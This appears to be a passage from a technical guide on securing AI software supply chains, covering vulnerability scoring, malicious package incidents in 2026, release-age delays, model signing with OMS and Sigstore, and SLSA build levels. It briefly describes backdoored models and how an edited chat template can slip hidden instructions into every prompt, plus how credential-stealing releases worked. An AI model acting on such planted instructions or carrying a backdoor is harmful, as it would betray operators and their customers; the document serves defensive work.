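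NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it accepts e-mailed requests to enrich particular ones. For open-source AI libraries, GitHub's advisories and OSV are better sources to check first, because they match on package names and don't depend on the NVD's product lists. The admission check also needs a rule for missing scores. If it blocks only scores of 9.0 and above, software may read an empty field as zero and let the component through.

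### Severity, predicted exploitation and known exploitation

Even with complete records, an operator with thousands of packages will find more flaws than it can fix at once. It can prioritize them by severity, likelihood of attack, or evidence that attackers have already exploited them.

| Measure | What it expresses | Main weakness as a blocking rule |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.0 or more | How much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be | Ignores whether anyone is attacking the flaw |
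| EPSS above a chosen level | The estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Can be low for a flaw that is new or in little-known software |
| Presence in the KEV catalogue | Reliable evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw | Comes too late for the first victims |

The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS) is a statistical model from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. CISA maintains the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (KEV) catalogue.

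Blocking on severity is the most cautious of the three rules and usually causes the most work, because it blocks every component with a critical flaw, whether or not attackers have shown interest in it. The base score also ignores how a company uses the software, so vLLM's score is 9.8 even on a server that handles only text. The rule still misses attacks that combine several lesser flaws, unless somebody scores the combination. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* classifies the weakness in vLLM as inserting sensitive information into a log file, which sounds minor, and a score for the leak alone would presumably have been well below 9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the company chose its highest rating because the whole chain lets an attacker without an account take over the server.

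With EPSS, the operator can choose how much work to accept and estimate how many exploited flaws that choice will miss. If the predictions are accurate, the expected number of exploited flaws among those set aside is the sum of their probabilities. An operator who sets aside 200 flaws with a probability of 1% each should expect attackers to exploit about two of them somewhere in the world within 30 days. The estimate does not show whether the operator will be among the targets. It is also less reliable for AI serving software if EPSS was trained on few attacks on such software.

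A KEV rule produces the fewest alarms, and each one is well founded. It cannot be the only rule for AI components, because someone has to notice an attack, trace it to a particular flaw and report it before CISA can list the flaw.

The measures work better together. A sensible policy blocks any component with an unresolved flaw in the KEV catalogue, whatever the flaw's CVSS score, quarantines components with other unresolved critical flaws, and uses EPSS to decide which of the remaining flaws to fix first. Before adopting each rule, the operator can test it by applying last year's advisories to its own inventory and counting how many components the rule would have stopped and how many of the flaws it would have let through were later exploited.

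### Whether models should have CVE numbers

The examples so far concern software that runs models. Few scanners would find an advisory about a model itself, and security specialists disagree about whether CVE numbers should cover models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in nearly all cases, CVEs should not be assigned to AI models. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA finds that most proposals for model CVEs instead describe a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property of models in general, such as memorising training data.

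NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. Likewise, a model that responds to a manipulative prompt is performing inference as designed, and the application should have restricted or filtered the request. When a pickle file runs code on loading, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the file format and the framework. The SGLang case fits this view because one change to the server protects it against every malicious template.

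NVIDIA would ask of any proposed model CVE whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users fix it. A CVE for each model that someone can trick with a clever prompt would fail the second test, because models in general have this weakness. It would also add to the submissions that NIST already cannot handle.

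The argument for model identifiers is that operators need to know which models are affected before they can act. If researchers find a backdoor in one popular model, the companies that run it can't learn this from a CVE for the serving software, because the software works correctly. NVIDIA partly agrees and makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, whose weights are a distinct object that people can track. NVIDIA believes that supply-chain checks often handle such cases better, but those checks don't help much when the publisher is the attacker.

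NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for prompts and data leakage, but its exception deserves more weight. Even so, CVE records would fit backdoored models poorly, because they usually describe a range of versions and a fixed release, while a model may have no version numbers and no fix except replacement. Others may also have fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model under new names, and the backdoor may survive in some of these copies. A notice listing the digest of each bad file would let an admission check block exact copies without a CVE number. Finding altered copies would require a record of each model's lineage.

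### Notices about malicious packages

Registries and databases already publish such notices for packages. After the attack on LiteLLM in early 2026, the Python community's database published PYSEC-2026-2 for LiteLLM and PYSEC-2026-3 for Telnyx, a communications library hit in the same campaign.

A malicious release needs a different response from a vulnerable one. Upgrading does not undo the damage if the code has already run and copied the company's passwords. The operator has to remove the package, isolate the machines that installed it and replace every credential those machines could reach. CVSS scores are of little use here, and a malware notice may have no CVE number, so rules based on CVSS, EPSS or KEV can miss it. An admission check should block any release with a confirmed malware notice, whatever its score.

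Notices also take time to appear. PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, received the first report of the malicious LiteLLM release 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload (*Incident Report*, 2026). An admission check in the first hour would therefore have found nothing, even if it had consulted every advisory database. PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour 12 minutes after the report, and by then users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the normal download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version.

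A clean result therefore means more for an older release than for a new one. Many people have had a chance to find and publish flaws in a version that has been in wide use for a year, while a clean result for a version released ten minutes ago shows only that nobody has reported a problem yet.

### The agent-framework compromise

In November 2026 attackers compromised `agent-framework`, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents, which has almost 200,000 downloads a month. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), Microsoft published version 1.26.0 on 12 November. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November someone uploaded version 1.26.1, which contained a program for stealing credentials.

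PyPI quarantined the release after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* similarly reports that the danger ended at roughly 21:20.

The malicious versions added a small file ending in `.pth` to the folder where Python keeps its packages. Python processes such files every time it starts, so the stealer ran even in programs that never used `agent-framework`. The framework kept working normally because both versions relied on Microsoft's genuine core package. The stealer searched settings, credential files and the memory of up to 300 other running processes for passwords and keys. It also requested fresh access tokens from Azure, Microsoft's cloud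 service. Version 1.26.2 added a search for tokens from GitHub's build service and renamed the startup file, so anyone who had checked only for the first version's file names would have missed it.

The damage was probably small. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's average download rate. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that limits how many requests it stores, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50. Each of those requests could still contain working keys to a company's cloud systems.

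No report explains how the attacker got the right to publish. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) points out that the upload of 1.26.2 showed the attacker still had access after the first quarantine. A tool that responded to the removal of 1.26.1 by fetching the next version would have installed malware again, so the safe choice was to go back to 1.26.0.

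GitHub's advisory database carried a notice about the two versions, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*. The notice helps companies find out whether they installed either version, but a check run when 1.26.1 first appeared could not have used it.

### A minimum release age

A simple defence is to refuse any release until it has been public for a set time, such as 24 hours. Developers often call this a *dependency cooldown*. It gives security researchers and registry staff time to find malware before the company installs it. The admission check automatically quarantines each new release and lifts the quarantine after the set time if no notice has appeared.

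A 24-hour rule would have stopped both malicious versions of `agent-framework` with more than 23 hours to spare. It would also have stopped the other 2026 compromises in the table. The times for LiteLLM and Telnyx come from PyPI, and the time for elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data and machine-learning systems, comes from Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026).

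| Malicious release | Time until quarantine or removal | Would a 1-hour delay have been enough? | Would 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, early 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | No | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | No | Yes |
| elementary-data 0.23.3 | About 12 hours | No | Yes |

The table makes the rule look better than it is because it includes only attacks that somebody caught within a day. Malware that did nothing visible for a week could go unnoticed until after the delay ended. PyPI's example uses three days, which leaves more room for error. If everyone waits, there could also be fewer people to notice an attack. Security companies that inspect new releases caught the `agent-framework` malware, but PyPI's 13 reports about LiteLLM came from concerned users, some of whom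 might not have looked at the release for another day if they had been waiting too.

A delay is especially useful against code that runs during installation, since a scan of the installed package comes too late. On 8 October 2026 attackers published a malicious version, 0.5.144, of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. When a developer installed the kit, the malicious code ran immediately on the developer's own machine, outside Tensorlake's isolation. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the release to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication.

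The Tensorlake malware also tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. In some circumstances, it could erase the victim's home directory after a stolen GitHub token was revoked. A company that finds such malware should therefore disconnect the affected machine before revoking the tokens.

The company should measure a release's age by the upload time of each file, not just the release date. An attacker with a stolen account could once add a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI, and a rule that looked only at the release date would have accepted it. In July 2026, PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026), but a release between one and 14 days old can still gain a file. The company should also check the advisories again when the delay ends, because PyPI's later quarantine will not delete any copy of the package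 that the company's internal mirror saved during the first hour.

The rule also delays security fixes. If a library's maintainers publish a critical advisory and the fixed version at the same time, a company with a 24-hour rule would run the vulnerable version for another day. During that day, attackers could read the advisory and compare the two versions to work out how to exploit the flaw.

PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with vulnerability scanning. Dependabot and Renovate, tools that propose package updates, skip the delay for security updates by default. The company can do the same manually by setting the delay to zero for one exact version.

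Such an exemption needs limits, because an attacker with a stolen account can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The company should grant it only when an independent advisory database lists that exact version as the fix, and should still delay any other new packages the update brings in. It can also use a mitigation to protect itself during the delay. For example, a company whose gateway already rejects images and video links could hold a new vLLM release for the full 24 hours.

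## Verifying signatures on models and packages

Unlike an advisory check, a signature check works as soon as a release is published. It tests whether the expected publisher approved the exact files the company received, so a flawed or malicious release from that publisher still passes.

### Signing and checking a model

A Python package usually arrives as one archive that a single signature can cover, but a model is a folder of separate files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the publisher signed each file separately, users could combine signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

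The *OpenSSF Model Signing* specification (OMS) prevents this with one signature for the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released it in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it works with any file format and any size of model. The publisher's signing program takes four steps:

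1. It computes a digest of every file in the folder. It can also split very large files and hash the pieces separately.
2. It writes a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. This list is also called a manifest, but it has nothing to do with the dependency manifests that package managers read.
3. It signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains the digests, this one signature covers every file on the list.
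4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a small separate file, usually `model.sig`. The model's own files do not change.

The operator then works in the other direction. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives this order:

1. Compare the signer's identity with the identities that the company trusts for this model.
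2. Verify the signature on the manifest.
3. Recompute the digests of the files on disk.
4. Compare them with the manifest. The model passes only if all of them match.

In practice, a tool checks the identity and the signature together, because the identity usually comes from a certificate that the tool must also verify. Red Hat tried this on a small model from IBM's Granite family. The signed model passed, but after the tester deleted the model's configuration file, `config.json`, the same command reported a signature mismatch, even though the weights were intact.

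CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature right after the download and again just before the program loads the model, since someone could change the files in between. A model hub can also check signatures and display the result on the model's page. The company should still run its own check, because an attacker who controls the hub also controls what the page displays.

### Stored keys, certificates and Sigstore

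OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign.

| Method | What the publisher protects | What the operator needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | A private key | The matching public key | Works offline, with no outside service | Nothing in the key shows whose it is |
| Certificate | A private key | A root certificate it trusts | Fits systems that many companies already run | A thief can sign until somebody notices |
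| Sigstore | A login account or build workflow | The expected identity and login provider | No long-lived key, and a public record of each signature | Depends on outside services |

A stored key suits a company that signs models for its own use, since it can give the public key directly to its servers. The signing tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key and make it much harder to copy.

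A certificate names the publisher that a public key belongs to, and a *certificate authority*, an organisation that both sides trust, confirms this. NVIDIA uses this method for the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs the check. The user should keep a copy of that certificate instead of fetching a new one each time, so that an attacker who later takes over the download server cannot replace it. Publishers can also sign their own certificates, but these prove little more than a bare key.

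With both methods, an attacker who steals the private key can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious updates to network-management software carried the vendor's signature. *Sigstore*, a free signing service that began as an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated build can prove its identity in a similar way.
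2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's identity for a short time.
4. The program signs the manifest. It never writes the private key to disk.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate together with a signed time.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks the signature. The check still works because the time recorded in the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Nobody can alter or delete log entries without detection, so a publisher can search the log for signatures it did not make.

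An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can still get a valid certificate. The certificate is recorded in a public log, but someone has to check the log to notice it. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, does not monitor its own log, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no outside party monitors it.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models. That is sensible for publishers who release models on the open internet, because Sigstore removes the common problem of losing a key. A stored key or an ordinary certificate is easier to use on networks with no internet connection.

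### A verification command for IBM's Granite models

IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore and publishes a command for checking them. With a variable in place of the web address of IBM's login service, it amounts to:

```
model_signing verify sigstore \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$IBM_LOGIN" \
  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes \
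  .
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `verify sigstore` | Check a signature that the publisher made with Sigstore |
| `--identity` | The account that must have signed |
| `--identity_provider` | The login service that must have confirmed the account |
| `--signature` | The file with the manifest and signature |
| `--ignore-paths` | Files and folders to leave out of the comparison |
| `.` | The folder that holds the model, here the current one |

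The two ignored paths contain records and settings for Git, the version-control program that downloads the model. Skipping them is harmless as long as the program that runs the model never reads them. If more paths were ignored, an attacker could change files there without making verification fail.

IBM's instructions also require the user to fetch the weight files with Git's large-file extension before running the check. Otherwise, the folder contains small placeholder files instead of weights, and the check fails even if nobody has tampered with the model. IBM describes the feature as experimental and warns that later versions may break it.

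The signing tool is also a component that needs to be verified. NVIDIA recommends installing it with pip's digest check, since a fake copy could approve any model or package.

### Choosing which identity to expect

The result of the verification command is only as trustworthy as the identity the operator supplies. Sigstore's documentation for the tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), explains that signing works with default settings but verification does not, because there is no sensible default for whom to trust.

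The operator should get the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's download page. For example, IBM publishes the signing identity for its Granite models on its own website, so an attacker who took over only the model repository could not change it. If the operator instead copies the identity from `model.sig` into the verification command, any signature will pass, including an attacker's.

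The rule should name the login provider as well as the account. Otherwise an attacker might find a less careful provider that confirms the same e-mail address for someone who doesn't own it. Capitalization can matter too, because a tool that does a case-sensitive comparison would treat two versions of an address as different accounts. IBM's page, for example, has the Granite address in lower case in its text but with capitals in its command.

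For an automated build, the signing identity is usually the build workflow. On GitHub, it includes the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A rule that accepts any workflow in the organisation is easier to maintain, but an attacker needs to compromise only the organisation's least protected repository. A rule that requires an exact identity is safer for components that will handle customer data.

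The expected signer may also differ from the model's developer. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs what it publishes there, so the company checking the copy should expect NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check does not show that Meta approved the copy.

### What "unverified" can mean

Many tools report only that a component is "unverified". That word covers several situations, and each calls for a different response.

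| State | Common causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | The publisher does not sign, or someone bypassed its usual release process | Rely on the other checks; quarantine if earlier releases had signatures |
| Invalid signature | Incomplete download, later edit, conversion to another format, or tampering | Block these files and download them again |
| Valid signature, unexpected identity | New account or workflow, a copy from someone else, or impersonation | Quarantine until the publisher confirms the signer |
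| Expired certificate | An old release, or a publisher who signed too late | Allow if a trusted timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime; otherwise quarantine |
| Valid signature, some files uncovered | Files that someone added after signing or left out on purpose | Remove the extra files; quarantine if the model needs them |

Most open-source components are unsigned, so blocking every unsigned component would stop nearly all work. A missing signature becomes suspicious when the publisher's earlier releases were signed. In March 2026, snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discussed a Python project whose attackers had uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. Python's new lockfile format can record who signed a package, so if the project had been signing its releases, users with such a lockfile would have noticed that something was wrong.

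Signatures often fail verification for reasons other than an attack. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) checked signatures from 2023 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. About 27% of them failed. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing keys, accounted for more than 99% of the failures. Only 0.2% of all signatures failed to match their file. The operator should therefore find out why a signature failed before treating it as an attack. A signature that can't be checked because the key is missing gives no more assurance than no signature. If a file's digest doesn't match, the operator should not run the file, whatever the cause.

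When a signature is valid but comes from an unexpected identity, the doubt is about the person or workflow that signed. The company should ask the publisher through a contact it already had, not through an address in the new release. If the publisher confirms the change, the company updates its rule and records who approved it. If the publisher denies having signed the files, the company should block them.

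An expired Sigstore certificate is harmless if a valid log timestamp shows that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. An older signature may contain only a date from the signer's own computer, which a thief with an old key could set to any day. Careless publishers also sign with expired keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that 16.8% of Maven files whose keys had expired were signed after the expiry date. Without a trusted timestamp, the company can still accept the file if it recorded the same digest before the certificate expired.

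### Files that the signature leaves out

If a signature covers only the weights, an attacker can still alter other files in the folder, which can control what the model does or run code on the server.

An attacker can tamper with the files that accompany a model's weights without changing the weights' digest. The *chat template* wraps every conversation before the model processes it, so an attacker who edits it can add a hidden instruction to each customer's question. In the SGLang flaw, a malicious template could also run Python code on the server. The configuration file describes the model's structure and can name the custom Python files that the `trust_remote_code` option allows to run. A changed tokenizer can turn the same sentence into different numbers, so the model receives different text from what the customer typed.

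A tool that checks only the files listed in the signed manifest will miss an extra Python file in the folder. The reference tool for OMS builds a new manifest from everything on disk and compares it with the signed one, so an extra file makes verification fail. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could also reject uploads containing files that are not in the manifest.

Strict comparison rejects the whole model if the publisher corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation and does not sign again. The company can avoid this, and still keep out any script an attacker has added, by copying only the files that match the signed manifest into an empty folder and loading the model from there. If the model will not load without a file the signature doesn't cover, the company should quarantine the model and ask the publisher to sign the complete set.

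CoSAI also allows an operator to verify only the files it uses, such as the safetensors weights in a repository that also contains a pickle version. This saves time, but the operator must then ensure that the loader cannot fall back to the pickle version.

### How common signing is

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four public registries. They counted files for Maven and PyPI, image tags for Docker Hub, and commits for Hugging Face. The table shows the results for 2023.

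| Registry | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures. Docker Hub's dedicated signing tool prevents publishers from uploading a faulty signature, which explains its perfect score. News of attacks, including the SolarWinds attack, made no measurable difference to signing. The comparison does not prove that the registries' rules caused the differences, but signing on PyPI also fell after it stopped encouraging signatures in 2018. Registry policies therefore seem more likely to increase signing than warnings to individual publishers.

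The Hugging Face figure covers only signed commits, about 1,240 out of two million. A signed commit protects one change, and unsigned changes can come before or after it. The count also predates OMS, so it doesn't show how many models on the site now have an OMS signature. Some large publishers have begun to use OMS, including NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025.

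PyPI removed its old signature system in May 2023 and replaced it in November 2024 with attestations that use Sigstore. Publishers get them by default if they use GitHub's build service with the standard upload step and *Trusted Publishing*, which lets the build service upload a release without a stored password. At launch, 20 of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, a post on the Python community's forum.

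Trusted Publishing has spread since then. PyPI (2025) reports that it accounts for a growing share of uploads, while total uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025. By PyCon US 2026, more than 50,000 projects used it, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI already had over 520,000 packages in 2024, so probably fewer than one in ten use it, and not all of those produce attestations.

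The npm registry signs packages itself. These signatures reveal changes made on the way from npm to the user, but not changes made inside npm before signing. Publishers rarely sign their packages. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite a 2023 count by Zahan and colleagues, who found signed releases on GitHub for only 0.1% of npm packages.

### Signatures that nobody checks

A signature protects only those who verify it. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners from 13 organisations. All 18 said their teams sign finished products. Only three said their teams verify signatures on outside components, and all three described this as optional.

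The same gap exists inside companies. Fourteen participants said their teams require developers to sign code changes, but only three reported checking those signatures. One said not much would happen if somebody stopped signing. Another said that, as far as they knew, no customers verified the signatures on their company's container images.

The practitioners rarely verified signatures because few open-source components have them, and confirming a stranger's identity gives little reason for trust. Many rely on scans, internal copies or their own builds instead. The participants were mostly specialists whom the researchers found through professional contacts, so verification is probably even rarer in ordinary companies.

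Six participants said their teams have someone review an outside component and then sign either the component or the review report, which helps when the component arrives unsigned. For the customer-service assistant, the company could inspect an unsigned adapter once, sign it with its own key, and let production load only adapters with that signature. The signature would expose any change made after the review, but it would not show who made the adapter.

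Verification also has to run automatically, so the company can build it into the step that loads the model. It can then test the check by deleting a file from a signed test model, as Red Hat did, and confirming that loading fails. This test is needed because valid models would load even if the check never ran.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues) examines how practitioners use Sigstore. Its 17 interviews appear to come from the same set as the earlier study's, so the two are not independent evidence. Eight participants praised how easy Sigstore is to use. Six had trouble with the public log, mainly because it could reveal confidential information about a company's software or they could not use it offline. Several large users ran into limits on how many signatures the free service accepts. Hardly anyone mentioned monitoring the log, although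 Sigstore depends on it to expose stolen accounts. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore to avoid the limits and keep its entries confidential, but only two participants had managed to set one up.

### The cost of hashing very large models

Verification has to read every byte of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up 8.6 GB in those tests. At the same rate, the 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take between six and seven minutes. This delay hardly matters for a single download, but it matters more for a company that starts new servers whenever customer traffic rises and wants to check the model each time.

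Hashing is slow partly because common algorithms work through a file in order, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Hashing several files at once or splitting large files speeds it up. Sentry, a research system from Purdue University, runs the hashing on a graphics processor (GPU), which can perform thousands of calculations at once.

Sentry uses a *Merkle tree*. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block independently. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one digest remains. Each round halves the number of digests, so GPT2-XL, which has about a million blocks, needs only about 20 rounds. A change to any block changes the final digest.

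The fastest design hashes the weights in place in GPU memory. It was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and algorithm, with the largest gain for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with special instructions, it was at most about 52 times as fast. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds, and GPT2-XL needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

Training data needs a different method, because training programs shuffle it and often mix several sources. Sentry hashes each sample and adds up the results for each source:

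H = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod q

Here h(x) is the digest of one sample, and "mod q" keeps the sum at a fixed length. Addition gives the same total in any order, so shuffling the samples does not change H. In a test with short texts, authentication took 76% of the data-processing time on the ordinary processor and 5% with Sentry.

Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware. Sentry hashes the weights in memory rather than the files on disk, so it cannot reuse an existing OMS signature, and the publisher would have to sign Sentry's digest as well.

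Sentry is best used in addition to the file check. It can detect weights that someone altered on the company's own disk after the download, but its model digest does not cover templates, configuration or loader code. It checks the weights only once they are in the GPU's memory, which is too late to stop code in a malicious pickle file from running.

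## What a genuine build record adds

A valid signature identifies who approved a component, but it does not show how the component was made. A build record provides some of this information by naming the source code, the build system and the build steps. In 2026, however, attackers published more than a hundred malicious releases with genuine build records. The company therefore needs to know which attacks a build record can expose and what to compare the record with.

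### Three kinds of signed claim

CoSAI recommends treating every signed record as a claim about a component, made by the publisher or third party that signed it. It calls this the *claimant model*. The operator relies on the claim only after deciding to trust the signer and verifying the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the operator knows who made it and can stop trusting them.

CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity, provenance and other properties.

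| Claim | Form | What the operator can conclude, if it trusts the signer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "This model has this digest" | The files are the ones the signer meant to release | Whether the files are safe |
| Provenance | "This process made the model from these inputs" | The model came from the named inputs and process | Whether the inputs were harmless |
| Other property | "This model has this property" | The signer vouches for the result, such as a test score, for these exact files | Whether the test was sound and suits the operator's use |

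If a laboratory signs a statement that the assistant's model scored 85% on a safety test, the company can be sure that the laboratory reported this score for these weights. The company still has to judge whether the laboratory ran the test properly and whether the test resembles its customers' questions.

CoSAI suggests signing both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between, and a claim signed only at publication does not cover that interval.

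CoSAI also argues that signing makes attacks harder, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must compromise several systems, such as the one that builds the component and the one that signs the claim. That is true only if the build and signing systems are separate. In several attacks in 2026, whoever controlled the build could also get the signature.

### Whom the user trusts at each build level

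The SLSA framework grades build records by how hard they are to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the package, possibly unsigned | Whoever supplied the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | The platform and every developer who can influence the build |
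| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | The platform |

Level 2 works well against impostors, because someone who uploads a fake package under a similar name cannot produce a signed record that names the real project's repository. Level 2 also exposes changes made after the build. However, a developer's build steps run close to the platform's signing credentials, so malicious code that gets into the build may be able to use those credentials.

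Level 3 is meant to prevent this, but the user still has to trust somebody. On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they did not write. SLSA notes that this moves the user's trust to whoever controls that workflow.

Somebody has to examine the build platform and decide how high an SLSA level to trust its signing key for, as the SLSA specification explains. An operator cannot determine the level from the build record alone. A company that overrates a platform will accept records that are weaker than it thinks.

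### Whom the user trusts for the source

Software built correctly from malicious source code is still malicious, so version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate *source track*, which SLSA's *Source* divides into four levels. At level 1, the project uses a version-control system such as Git. At level 2, the service that hosts the code preserves its full history and issues signed records of who changed what and when. At level 3, the service also continuously enforces the project's own rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches, the lines of development the project makes its releases from.

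Up to level 3, the user has to trust the hosting service and, depending on the project's rules, perhaps a single maintainer. At level 4, one dishonest or hacked maintainer can no longer get a malicious change into the source alone, though two together can. If an administrator switches off a rule, the project can claim that rule again only for changes made after it is restored, so an operator who checks the source records can notice the gap.

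SLSA does not assess the quality of the code or protect against a publisher who is hostile from the start. A package's SLSA level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a level 3 package can include a library with no build record.

### TanStack: accurate records for malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes libraries for web applications. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that this took six minutes. One of the packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other publishers' packages, including the official TypeScript client of the AI company Mistral.

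The attackers published to npm without stealing a maintainer's password. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's own access rights. That code left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. A maintainer later triggered a genuine release run, which loaded those files. The malicious code then took the run's short-lived identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports TanStack's statement that nobody had stolen its npm tokens.

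The build records correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because that workflow had been running.

Unit 42 and another security company, StepSecurity, described the records as SLSA level 3, which would mean that the framework's highest build level had failed against a real attack. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that the build platform did not meet level 3, and that npm's built-in records reach only level 2. At level 3, a build must not be able to alter a cache that another build uses, influence a later build's environment, or reach the platform's signing secrets. The attack did all three, and the project concludes that a platform that met level 3 would have prevented the cache tampering.

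The reply from SLSA is convincing about how SLSA defines its levels. The disagreement is still a problem for operators, because if security companies can mistake level 2 for level 3, the person who writes a company's admission rules can too.

Another sign of trouble, outside the build records, was that both release runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests had caught a problem. SLSA says an alert on packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

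### LiteLLM: a signed release from the wrong source

LiteLLM responded to a compromise in March 2026 by strengthening its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate repositories for testing and releasing, Trusted Publishing on PyPI, and signed container images. Each release also needed approval from a special account tied to one device in the company's office.

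On 21 October, attackers used this process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives LiteLLM's final account, which corrects some of its early explanations. In May, the company had accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key for its agent platform. It noticed the error and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the platform and found a GitHub token with owner rights to all the company's repositories. The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

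Eleven days later, the attacker overrode the protection on the release branch and changed the pipeline to take its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker then used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. The office device would normally have prevented this, but earlier that week LiteLLM had let any two engineers approve releases to ship bug fixes faster.

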